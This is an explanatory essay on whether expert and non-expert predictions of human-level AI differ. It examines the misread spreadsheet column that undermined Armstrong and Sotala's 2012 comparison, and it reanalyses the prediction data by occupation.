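# Why expert and non-expert AI timeline predictions looked statistically alike

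## What the 2012 comparison reported

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared 95 published predictions of when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive, and reported that they could not tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. That finding is unsound because it relied on a misread spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, so the two groups were not properly experts and non-experts. Even with everyone in the right group, the groups were so small that only a large difference would have been detectable. The comparison also covered only the dates people gave, not their accuracy, as there was no human-level AI at the time to check them against. Experts may still be no better at this than anyone else, but the 2012 comparison is weak evidence for that.

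### Background

A timeline prediction is a statement that gives or implies a date by which human-level AI will exist. Armstrong and Sotala used "human-level AI" to mean a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's; the more modern term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Such predictions are about as old as computers. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would have a 30% pass rate on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Later writers said human-level AI was imminent, a century or more away, or impossible.

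Most people who see such a date cannot check the reasoning behind it, so they would like to know whether an AI researcher's date deserves more weight than a journalist's. If researchers know something useful, their dates should differ from other people's, lie closer together, or come true more often.

Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong's post releasing the data, *AI timeline prediction data*, credits Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter with gathering the predictions and Sotala with categorising them. Luke Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for the work.

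Wang and Potter found 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. The number is so high because Armstrong and Sotala counted any claim that changes what a person should expect of the future as a prediction. They included claims that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment, that someone could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it, and that nobody will build one without a new understanding of epistemology. None of these claims gives a date. Only 95 of the 257 predictions do, and those 95 are the 2012 dataset. The comparison therefore leaves out people who thought human-level AI would never come, whether they were experts or not.

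The 95 predictions came in many formats, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down. If a predictor gave a year a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He counted a survey of many experts as one prediction and used the median respondent's date. When a predictor gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligent AI, he left it unadjusted, because the list held about as many of one kind as of the other. For phrases like "within thirty years", he read the surrounding text and made a judgment call.

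Armstrong was open about how subjective this was. He posted a second copy of the data without his own estimates and invited readers to make theirs. The midpoint rule is probably the weakest part. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, a person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and one who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet the rule can put them fifty years apart. Some of the disagreement in the data may therefore be disagreement about wording. (Over the whole dataset, Armstrong's dates had a median of 2030 and a mean of 2040, the mean being higher because of a few very distant dates.)

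### The figures

Armstrong and Sotala reported 62 "expert" and 33 "non-expert" predictions. They described the experts as people with expertise in relevant fields, such as AI research or software development, and the non-experts as journalists, writers and amateurs. Armstrong classed himself as a non-expert for his 2007 prediction, which he no longer stood by, that AI would arrive in 2207.

Armstrong and Sotala then compared the groups by eye on two kinds of chart. The first plotted each predicted date against the year of the prediction. Gaps of fifty years between expert dates were common, which Armstrong and Sotala took as strong evidence that the experts were not predicting well. They also saw no difference between experts and non-experts on this chart.

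The second kind of chart showed the waiting time, the number of years between each prediction and the predicted arrival of AI. Armstrong and Sotala used it to test an old joke that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence that experts favour that range, and found the non-expert figure more disturbing because the two charts were "almost identical". A chart of 15 predictions that had already failed also looked similar.

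The 2012 comparison suggested that predictors favor dates about twenty years away because such dates earn them credit for working on something relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong in mid-career. It also tested a rival explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. It rejected the law because only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) for which it could estimate the predictor's date of death fell within five years of that date.

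The paper gives little numerical support for "almost identical". It reports no average waiting time for either group and no statistical test. The only figure it gives for both groups is the share of predictions in a single ten-year window, and about two thirds of the expert predictions and three fifths of the others lie outside that window. The tails look a little different, with three expert predictions (5%) and four non-expert predictions (12%) naming dates beyond 2100. With so few predictions, this difference could easily be chance.

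### Three claims in one

"Experts are indistinguishable from non-experts" can mean at least three things, and readers have taken all of them away from the paper:

- The two groups' dates are centred alike, so that a typical expert expects about the same wait as a typical non-expert.
- Experts agree with one another no more closely than non-experts do.
- Experts are no more accurate.

The waiting-time charts bear only on the first claim. Suppose three experts make predictions in 1990, 2000 and 2010, and say that AI is 40, 30 and 20 years away, so all three predict 2030. Suppose three non-experts, in the same years, say 20, 30 and 40, so they predict 2010, 2030 and 2050. Both groups produce the same chart of waiting times, because each has one 20, one 30 and one 40. But the experts agree perfectly, while the non-experts are decades apart. If AI arrives in 2030, every expert is right and two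 of the three non-experts are off by twenty years. Real predictors are much less tidy, but the example shows that two groups with identical charts can still differ greatly in agreement and accuracy.

Armstrong and Sotala's evidence for the second claim was the fifty-year gaps and their impression that the two groups looked equally scattered. The nearest thing to a test came two years later. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gave standard deviations, a measure of how far dates typically lie from their group's average, of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. These are close, but the calculation leaves out every date beyond 2100. That removes a larger share of the non-experts' dates, including Armstrong's own 2207, and so probably understates their spread. The calculation also pools predictions from six decades. If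 everybody had always said "twenty years from now", the dates would still be spread over sixty years because people spoke at different times. So the figures are a rough guide to how much people disagreed at any one moment.

The scatter does say something about accuracy, though not about who is more accurate. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so if two experts name dates fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. The general rule is that a group's average squared error equals the square of its standard deviation plus the square of the distance between its average date and the true one:

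average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average date − true date)²

With a standard deviation of 26 years, the experts' typical error (the square root of the left-hand side) is at least 26 years, whatever the true date. This is a decent argument that experts as a group were poor at the task. It doesn't show whether they did better than non-experts, because the second term could be very different for the two groups. If the experts' average date were exactly right and the non-experts' average were thirty years off, the experts' typical error would be 26 years and the non-experts' about 40.

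Armstrong and Sotala knew they had not shown the third claim. Right after calling the charts almost identical, they conceded that "this does not preclude the possibility of experts being more accurate". They took the similarity as a hint that experts and non-experts "may be using similar psychological procedures" to arrive at a date. They also had a theoretical reason to expect little from experts, based on psychological research into the kinds of task that experts do badly.

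The concession had little effect on how they summarized their findings. Their introduction denies that anyone is an "AI expert" where dates are concerned, and their conclusion finds "no indication that experts brought any added value". Strictly, the conclusion reports only a lack of evidence, but it is easily read as evidence that experts add nothing. Armstrong's talk at the Singularity Summit that year, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), came closer to saying so. He told the audience that the charts do not prove that experts lack deep insight, but then said, "Your guess is probably as good as an expert's, which is bad." He advised being more uncertain in both directions, and gave his own 80% range for the arrival of AGI as something like 5 to 100 years. The scatter in the predictions is enough to make that advice sensible, even without the claim about non-experts.

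In the discussion under *How We're Predicting AI*, the November 2012 forum post that announced the paper, one commenter praised the paper overall but thought its criticism of expert predictions was "pretty weak" and wanted a more rigorous assessment. The same commenter wondered whether the non-experts were just following the experts. This is a good objection, because if journalists get their dates from researchers, the two groups' predictions will look alike regardless of how much the researchers know, and the similarity is no reason to disregard the researchers. Another participant remembered many non-experts doing this. A third had the opposite impression, that predictors very rarely quote one another, and nobody in the thread settled the question.

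### The finding after 2012

The 2014 paper was a longer journal article, which Armstrong and colleagues had submitted in March 2013, three years before anyone noticed the misread column. It repeats the finding that there is "no evidence that expert predictions differ from those of non-experts" as one of four main conclusions drawn from the same 95 predictions. It also describes the predictions as little better than random guesses. The list of conclusions does not repeat the concession about accuracy. A footnote adds a new caution that experts who choose to publish a prediction may hold different opinions from the mainstream of their field. An earlier passage, on methods of prediction, advises non-experts not to "confidently reject expert judgement out of hand", which is somewhat at odds with the finding.

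After Grace's correction, Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted that the comparison was flawed but defended the broader conclusion that AI experts are not good at predicting timelines. Experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area would be very hard to develop. These points are fair, but they only address whether experts are good predictors in absolute terms. Someone choosing between an expert's date and a layman's needs to know which is better.

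Later authors have mostly cited this work for things other than the comparison. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of expert opinion, cited the 2014 paper for the remark that predictions about AI are often not very accurate, and added that they tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when one asks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, still cited Armstrong and Sotala for the tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, but cautioned that the dataset is limited. The misread column does not affect that result, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead however one sorts the people who made them.

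## Deciding who counts as an expert

Armstrong and Sotala said they separated experts from non-experts by expertise in relevant fields, and their standard was fairly low. Armstrong's forum post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), which gave the results before the paper came out, required experts to have only "some degree of expertise" in a field relevant to AI.

The spreadsheet has no column for this. It has eight columns for how a predictor arrived at a date, and the analysis used one of them, "expert authority", as if it were a list of experts. Six of the eight labels match the paper's own list of prediction methods:

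- **Causal model:** the predictor reasons from known causes to a result, as in physics.
- **Non-causal model:** the predictor extends a trend without explaining it. The usual example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.
- **Outside view:** the predictor groups AI with similar cases and expects it to follow the same pattern.
- **Philosophical argument:** the predictor argues from general considerations about minds or machines, sometimes to the conclusion that AI is impossible.
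- **Expert authority:** the reader has to trust an expert's judgment, because the stated argument doesn't fully support the date.
- **Non-expert authority:** the date rests on the judgment of a non-expert, or of an expert in some other field.

The other two labels are "restatement" and "unclear".

The label "expert authority" therefore describes an argument. A professor of AI who says "about 2040, in my judgment" gets the label, but the same professor might not get it for reaching 2040 by extrapolating computer speeds. The paper explains the label about a dozen pages before the comparison. Readers could not tell that the label and the list of experts were the same thing.

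The label is hard to apply even for its intended purpose, because many predictions mix methods. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who combined a causal model, Moore's law and the outside view, but relied mainly on his own expertise. Armstrong and colleagues, who renamed the label "expert judgement" in their 2014 paper, noted that an expert who uses Moore's law to find a date still has to judge how much computing power is enough. By that reasoning, nearly every expert's prediction should have the label, but several well-known AI researchers don't have it in the spreadsheet.

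### How Grace found the error

Katja Grace reported the problem on the AI Impacts website on 17 May 2016. She had already gone through the data for AI Impacts' own analysis. When a reader asked how she had noticed the error, she said she didn't remember well, but guessed that she had wanted to see how the expert comparison would look without the records AI Impacts had deleted. She needed a column that separated experts from non-experts to do this, and she couldn't find one.

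Grace gave three reasons for thinking that "expert authority" had taken its place. No other column was a plausible substitute. The label applies to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. And Sotala, who had categorised the data, thought this must be what had happened.

The matching numbers are good evidence that the label was used in the comparison, since an exact match would otherwise have been unlikely. They count as only one coincidence, because any column with 62 of the 95 records marked leaves 33 unmarked. Sotala's agreement more or less settles the matter. He wrote that he had coded the data one way, and blamed "a communication error and a misunderstanding about what the data meant".

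Armstrong and Sotala had already had one mix-up over the same data. Armstrong's August 2012 post originally said that the database did not include the predictors' ages. A reply under the post explained that the ages were in a file Armstrong wasn't looking at, and Sotala then ran the missing analysis. A misread column is harder to notice than missing ages, because it still produces numbers. Armstrong would not have spotted the error from his own record either. That record must lack the "expert authority" label, since it ended up among the non-experts, where he thought he belonged.

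Sotala was embarrassed by the error but proud that he and Armstrong had shared their data, which let Grace find it. His pride was fair, although the data had been public for more than three years by then. Readers could recheck the "median" dates without knowing who was an expert.

The correction has barely reached the published papers, so someone who finds either one through a citation could easily miss the problem. Sotala, in *Academic Papers*, the list of publications on his website, warns that one conclusion of the 2012 paper is flawed and refers readers to Grace's article. The list has no warning beside the 2014 paper, and neither does the Oxford Martin School's page for it. MIRI's edition of the 2012 paper mentions "minor changes", but its abstract still calls expert predictions indistinguishable from non-expert ones, as does the abstract of Springer's 2015 reprint. The reprint came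 out a year before Grace's article, but its catalogue entry shows no later erratum.

### Who was in each group

From the comments in the spreadsheet and their context, Grace inferred that "expert authority" covered two situations. In one, an expert gave a date from intuition, without further justification. In the other, a non-expert relied on what experts thought. The comparison therefore sorted people like this:

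| | Date rests on an expert's unexplained judgment | Date rests on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor is an expert** | "Expert" | "Non-expert" |
| **Predictor is not an expert** | "Expert" | "Non-expert" |

Only the top-left and bottom-right cells are correct. How much harm this did depends on how many people were in the other two.

Grace did not classify everyone, but she named some people who seemed misclassified to her if an expert is someone who works or has worked in AI. The "non-experts" included Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI; Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a general intelligence; and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics. The "experts" included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach, who wrote an article about a robot called Shakey for *Life* magazine in 1970. Darrach was presumably labelled an expert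 because he passed on what researchers had told him.

Five people were classed as experts for at least one prediction and as non-experts for at least one other: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the mathematician I. J. Good, and Kurzweil. Grace remarked that agreement between experts and non-experts is less surprising when they are "literally the same people". But these repeat entries make up only a little over 10% of the data, so she did not think they were the main problem.

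Armstrong and Sotala accidentally compared predictions that rest on expert authority with predictions that rest on anything else. The two groups have much the same waiting times. Grace doubted that this shows an explicit argument makes little difference to the date a person gives, because whether somebody gives reasons on a particular occasion seems fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends. Grace's methodological objection seems right, and it also makes the comparison a poor guide to experts, since each group mixes experts and non-experts.

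### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Mislabelling usually makes two groups look more alike than they are, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that real experts expect to wait *E* years for human-level AI on average, and real non-experts *N* years. Let *p* be the share of labelled experts who really are experts, and *q* the share of labelled non-experts who really are non-experts. The labelled experts then have an average wait of *pE* + (1 − *p*)*N*, and the labelled non-experts have an average of *qN* + (1 − *q*)*E*. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

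observed gap = true gap × (*p* + *q* − 1)

If the labels are perfect, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the measured gap equals the true gap. If the labels were random, *p* and *q* would add up to about 1 and the measured gap would be close to zero. The same formula works for percentages, such as the share of each group that expects AI in 16 to 25 years, but it isn't exact for medians.

Grace counted "only about 10 obviously dubious entries" of this sort, and thought another 30 dubious for other reasons. She did not say how the ten divide between the groups, so the calculation has to assume a split. A plausible one counts Bostrom and Darrach as two errors among the experts, and Goertzel, Hutter and Warwick as three among the non-experts. The five people who appear in both groups have one misplaced record each. If Kurzweil counts as a futurist and the other four as experts, those records add one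 error among the experts and four among the non-experts.

The totals are then three wrong records out of 62 and seven out of 33, so *p* is 59/62, or about 0.95, and *q* is 26/33, or about 0.79. The factor is 0.95 + 0.79 − 1 = 0.74, which means a true gap of 20 years would have appeared as about 15. The 2012 paper's figures for the 16-to-25-year window differ by 5.5 percentage points before rounding (34% of experts against 39% of non-experts). Dividing by 0.74 to undo the dilution raises that difference to about 7.5 points, which is still small.

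The ten errors would not have hidden a large difference in spread either. If the two groups had the same average date, but the true standard deviation was 20 years for experts and 30 for non-experts, the mislabelling would have changed those figures to about 21 and 28. These are still much further apart than the 2014 paper's figures of 26 and 27.

If 19 of the 62 "experts" and 13 of the 33 "non-experts" were in the wrong group, about a third of the dataset, the factor would fall to 0.30. A true gap of 20 years would then have appeared as 6 years, and the 5.5-point difference would imply a true difference of about 18 points. This many errors is possible. Grace said she had not checked the data carefully, so the number of wrong labels is probably at least ten. But she thought that expertise and "expert authority" were "fairly related", which suggests that the true factor is closer to 0.74 than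 to 0.30.

The formula also assumes that misplaced people are typical of the group they really belong to, which may be wrong here. Goertzel and Hutter are AGI researchers, who tend to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. If the seven misplaced experts each expected AI ten years sooner than a typical expert, they would lower the "non-expert" average by roughly another two years. The true factor would then be somewhat worse than 0.74.

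The known labeling errors alone probably don't explain why the two groups looked alike, because most of a large gap would have remained despite them. Either the true gap was modest, or many more labels were wrong, or there were too few predictions to distinguish a real gap from chance. Grace concluded that the result is weak evidence about experts either way, which is reasonable because nobody had yet run the comparison with the right labels.

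### A better way to code expertise

Fixing the column requires a definition of "expert", and the obvious starting point is a person's field. Armstrong and Sotala counted software development as a relevant field, which would let in a very large number of programmers. Grace's working definition, people who work or have worked in AI, is narrower and leaves out Bostrom, who has spent years studying the future of AI. Both rules are defensible, but the choice depends on what is being tested. Grace's rule suits a test of whether building AI helps a person predict it, while a test of whether studying the question helps would have to count Bostrom as an expert.

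The choice of who counts as an expert can shift the median forecast by a decade or more, even among people who all have some claim to expertise. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey of four groups about when machines might be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people from AGI conferences, 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors. For a 90% chance, the medians ranged from 2065 in the AGI group to 2093 in the Greek group.

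Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were leading experts, meaning among the 100 most cited authors in AI. He also pointed out that much AI research is about narrow tasks, such as playing Go or reading mammograms, and expected researchers outside AGI to be more cautious about dates. Anyone can check a citation ranking, but it measures a researcher's influence on other researchers, and it is not obvious that this has much bearing on how well they predict when a technology will arrive.

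A forecasting record is more relevant. Armstrong and Sotala listed a good track record among the few objective reasons to prefer one expert over another. They also stressed that experts do best when they quickly find out whether they were right. AI researchers get quick feedback on whether a program works, but almost none on whether a predicted date for human-level AI is accurate, so their skill at building programs might not carry over to predicting timelines.

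Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that if anyone could be considered an AI expert in 1955, it was the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon. The organisers badly underestimated the difficulty of the problem. Armstrong and colleagues call the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, an intelligent outsider, yet they judge his 1965 criticisms of the field to have been remarkably prescient. The contrast shows why a coder should not use accuracy to decide who was an expert, since counting Dreyfus as one because he was right would make experts look good by definition. It is a single hand-picked case, so it doesn't show that outsiders usually do better.

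It would be better to give field, seniority and forecasting record separate columns than to reduce them to a single yes or no for expertise, because an analyst can combine the columns later but cannot recover the details from a yes or no. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly discusses five types of expert, each with different weaknesses.

The coders should also write down the rule before they see any dates. Otherwise they may be tempted to classify someone as a non-expert for predicting AI in 2207. Armstrong similarly asked readers to settle their criteria for judging the dates in advance. The 2012 paper recommends judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. When coding expertise, the coders should instead see the predictor's name and career but not the prediction.

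Two people should then apply the rule independently. If they disagree about ten of the 95 records, the analyst can run the comparison both ways and see whether the result changes. A second coder might not have prevented the 2012 error, because it arose after the coding, when someone mistook a column about arguments for a column about people. A written definition beside the column would have helped more, and so would a quick look at the names. If seven of the 33 "non-experts" really were AI researchers, checking ten of the 33 at random would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one of them. The analyst should check the smaller group first, because each error there distorts the comparison nearly twice as much as one in the larger group.

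Finally, each person should count once. Sotala had already applied this rule in August 2012, when he tested whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes. He kept only each person's earliest prediction so that a few individuals wouldn't dominate a small dataset, which cut 66 predictions to 46. The comparison of experts with non-experts did not remove repeat predictions. AI Impacts later used a looser rule, removing repeat predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. This keeps changes of mind over a career but lets some people count twice. AI Impacts also removed the summary results of large surveys, which makes sense here because a survey median has no occupation to code.

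## Sorting the same predictions again by occupation

By the time Grace found the misread column in 2016, her research project had already edited the 2012 dataset and sorted its predictors by occupation into four groups (AI Impacts, 2015). In her correction, Grace offered these groups as the best available stand-in for experts and non-experts, and thought their predictions looked fairly different. Whether they look different depends mostly on how one combines the groups.

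### The edited dataset

AI Impacts started with 95 predictions and ended with about 65. Besides survey results and close repeats, it removed duplicates from different sources, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some data whose collection seemed biased. It also added a few predictions that the original search missed. The deleted entries are still on a separate sheet of the spreadsheet, most with an explanation, so anyone who disagrees can put them back.

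The edits changed Armstrong's dates little overall. The median stayed at 2030, and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts did not recheck the 2012 paper's findings on the edited dataset because most of them depended on judgment, such as whether a difference between experts and non-experts was "visible". This was reasonable, but if it had tried, someone would probably have noticed a year sooner that the spreadsheet had no column for experts.

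### Which year to record

AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two of its own. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which a speaker implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year at which the speaker implies that AI is still less likely than not. Some statements give both dates and some give only one:

| Statement | Minimum probable year | Maximum improbable year |
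|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | none | 2080 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000 AD" | 3000 | none |

All the group figures below use the minimum probable year, which involves less guesswork than the midpoint of a range but tends to be too late. The person in the last row may well expect AI this century, yet is recorded as 3000. The recorded year can also depend on the question. Someone who expects AI by 2020 will answer yes to "Will there be AI in 2060?" and be recorded as 2060. AI Impacts therefore treats the recorded years as an upper limit on when people think AI becomes more likely than not. The median for the whole edited dataset is 2037, seven years later than the median of Armstrong's dates. This lateness would distort a comparison between groups if one group gave loose outer limits more often than another.

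### The four groups

AI Impacts classed people as AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists or "others" by their apparent research areas and activities. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, called the procedure "quick and imprecise", as it relied mostly on one colleague's knowledge of the fields and the people, plus some Googling. The colleague did not think he had looked at the predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them already, so the coding was not properly blind, though it at least classified people rather than their arguments.

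| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Predictions before 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 0 | – |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 7 | 1988 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 or 2031 | 8 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 3 | 2036 |
| Everyone | 41 | 2042 | 18 | 2024 or 2025 |

Two cells each list two years because the dataset page and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* give dates one year apart, which makes no practical difference.

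Since 2000, futurists and AGI researchers have predicted about the same dates. Other AI researchers have given dates about two decades later, and the "others" have given later dates still. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is about five years among the most optimistic people in each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic. About 85% of the AGI researchers (presumably 11 of the 13) gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher outside AGI.

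The median for "others" is the least reliable. When AI Impacts compared the dataset with surveys, it used 2062 instead of 2101, without explaining why. The group has six predictions, so its median is the average of the third and fourth, and correcting or adding a single record can move it by decades. Both figures are later than the AI researchers' median of 2051.

Grace also warned against reading much into the contrast between futurists and "others". The line between a futurist and someone who merely makes claims about the future is blurry, and she suspected that her colleague might have labeled people futurists partly because they were confident about futuristic technology. If so, the sorting itself created some of the contrast.

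The pre-2000 medians are also misleading, because many of the early AI researchers made their predictions much earlier than the futurists did. The median predicted date was 1988 for the AI researchers and 2031 for the futurists, and 5 of the 7 early AI researchers predicted dates earlier than any given by the early futurists. In a 2016 review of past AI forecasts, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy counted five forecasts by the first AI scientists, all from before 1971, and only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992. AI Impacts thought these earlier starting points explained at least part of the difference between the two groups.

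The same problem could affect the figures since 2000, because those predictions span at least 12 years and AI Impacts had not checked whether AGI researchers tended to make theirs earlier. But even if every AGI researcher had made their prediction in 2000 and every other AI researcher in 2012, the difference in timing would account for only about 12 of the 18 years between their medians.

People may also have been predicting different things. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Update on all the AI predictions* that some people use "human-level AI" to mean a nearly perfect replica of a human, while others mean software that can undercut a human worker without resembling one. Some require consciousness. If AGI researchers had an easier target in mind than other AI researchers, they could give earlier dates without being any more optimistic.

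A later survey avoids both problems because everyone answered the same questions in the same summer. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. They received complete answers from 45 people at a conference on human-level AI, which incorporated the annual AGI conference, and from 119 people at two general AI conferences. In one question, they asked when a single, broadly capable system would be able to do 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. After they adjusted for job, region and gender, people from the human-level AI conference expected to wait a little under half as long as the rest (the coefficient on the logarithm of the waiting time was −0.774, and *e*^−0.774 is about 0.46).

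The edited dataset gives a similar ratio. Counting from 2010, the median prediction is 23 years away for AGI researchers and 41 years away for other AI researchers, a ratio of 0.56. The two sources measure different things, so the match is only rough, but the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is probably real.

The medians are less reliable than the gap. They come from people who chose to make a public prediction, and AI Impacts found that such statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. The predictions are also old, and opinion in the field can move by more than a decade in a year. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 one.

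### Armstrong's redone chart

After Grace found the error, Armstrong redrew the 2012 chart of waiting times for the four groups, and Grace published his results with the correction. He measured each wait from the year of the prediction to AI Impacts' minimum probable year, and grouped the waits into five-year bars, with a final bar for those over 75 years. Using waiting times makes it possible to compare people who said "twenty years" in different decades.

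| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away | Likely group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% (7) | 8% (1) | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% (6) | 23% (5) | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% (7) | 20% (3) | 15 |
| Others | 13% (1) | 50% (4) | 8 |
| Everyone | 36% (21) | 22% (13) | 58 |

Armstrong gave only the percentages, so the counts in the table are inferred from them. The inference is fairly safe because the groups are so small. For example, the smallest group in which whole numbers of people round to both 54% and 8% has 13 members, with seven in the 10-to-25-year band and one beyond 75 years. If the total is no more than the 65 predictions in the edited dataset, only the counts shown reproduce all ten percentages. They also fit AI Impacts' own figures. Adding its predictions from before and after 2000 gives groups of 13, 23, 14 and 9, each within one of the size in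 the table, and AI Impacts was still correcting the data.

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but noted that AGI researchers were optimistic, much like futurists, and that "others" were pessimistic. He also thought that every group except "others" still had a clear tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. That seems too strong for AI researchers outside AGI, since six of them chose that range and five chose dates more than 75 years away.

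The band is also wider than the ten-year band in the 2012 paper, which ran from 16 to 25 years and held 36% of all predictions in the original data. In the edited data, a band must span fifteen years to hold the same share. The old joke about AI being twenty years away may therefore fit the edited data less well, although the change in how AI Impacts recorded dates could also explain the wider band.

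### How pooling decides the result

The 2012 paper compared two groups, so anyone who wants to repeat its comparison has to merge these four. The obvious way is to put all the researchers on one side and everyone else on the other. Then 13 of the 35 researchers (37%) predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, and so did 8 of the 23 non-researchers (35%). This looks just like the 2012 finding, and this time the people are in groups based on what they do. Other mergers give quite different results:

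| Counted as experts | Counted as non-experts | Experts predicting 10–25 years | Non-experts predicting 10–25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers, including AGI | Futurists and others | 13 of 35 (37%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| All AI researchers, including AGI | Others | 13 of 35 (37%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| All AI researchers and futurists | Others | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| AGI researchers | Everyone else | 7 of 13 (54%) | 14 of 45 (31%) |
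| AI researchers outside AGI | Futurists and others | 6 of 22 (27%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

There is a reasonable case for each row's choice of who counts as an expert. For example, someone might exclude AGI researchers for being too invested in their own projects. Depending on the choice, experts are about as likely as non-experts to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, much more likely, or somewhat less likely.

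This happens because a pooled percentage is an average weighted by group size. The non-experts' 35% combines fifteen futurists at 47% with eight "others" at 13%, and describes neither group well. The researchers' 37% combines thirteen AGI researchers at 54% with twenty-two other AI researchers at 27%. Each side includes a group that often predicts AI in 10 to 25 years and a group that does so much less often, and the two averages happen to be close.

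Expert and non-expert predictions would not have looked alike if the dataset had contained a different mix of people. Suppose the experts had been 22 AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers, the non-experts had been 8 futurists and 15 "others", and each of these four groups had kept its own percentage. The experts' share would rise to 44% and the non-experts' would fall to 24%, widening the gap from two points to twenty.

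The mix of forecasts depended a lot on where people looked. Open Philanthropy sorted the same 65 forecasts by social origin and attributed 18 of them to a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a forum created by MIRI, which had also commissioned the original data. Open Philanthropy suggested that people with connections in machine learning might have found a fairly different set.

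These connections make "non-expert" an odd label for the futurists. Many of them had spent years discussing advanced AI with one another, so they had probably thought about when human-level AI would arrive far more than the average journalist, and perhaps more than many AI researchers. Their dates may resemble those of AGI researchers because the two groups read the same arguments, or because both attract people who are optimistic about technology. In either case, we can't infer much from the resemblance about what an ordinary outsider would predict.

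The "Others" are not all ordinary members of the public either. Kruel's interviewees included the historian Richard Carrier, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has won a Fields Medal. Sorting by occupation would presumably put all three in this group, since they are outsiders to AI.

The "expert" category also combines two distinct groups, AGI researchers and the many AI researchers who work on narrow tasks. AGI researchers might know more about the question, or they might have been more optimistic to begin with, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests. Either way, the average for "AI experts" depends heavily on how many of each the sample contains. Grace estimated that the mix could shift the experts' median date by around two decades.

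Pooling makes the two groups look alike in the 10-to-25-year band, but some difference remains among the most distant dates. Six of the 35 researchers (17%) put AI more than 75 years away, compared with seven of the 23 non-researchers (30%). That difference comes from only a few people, since the two percentages would have been equal if three of those seven non-researchers had named closer dates.

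## Testing whether a difference could have been seen

In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong pointed out two small differences between the experts' and amateurs' charts. The experts' chart had a bump at about 50 years that the amateurs' lacked, and the amateurs were more likely to put AI over 75 years away. Soon after he posted his first results in August 2012, a reader replied that these differences were "clearly within the range of random fluctuations", and was over 95% confident that a formal analysis would find no difference between the groups. Armstrong agreed, and said he hadn't run one because, with so little data and the potential biases, it would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty".

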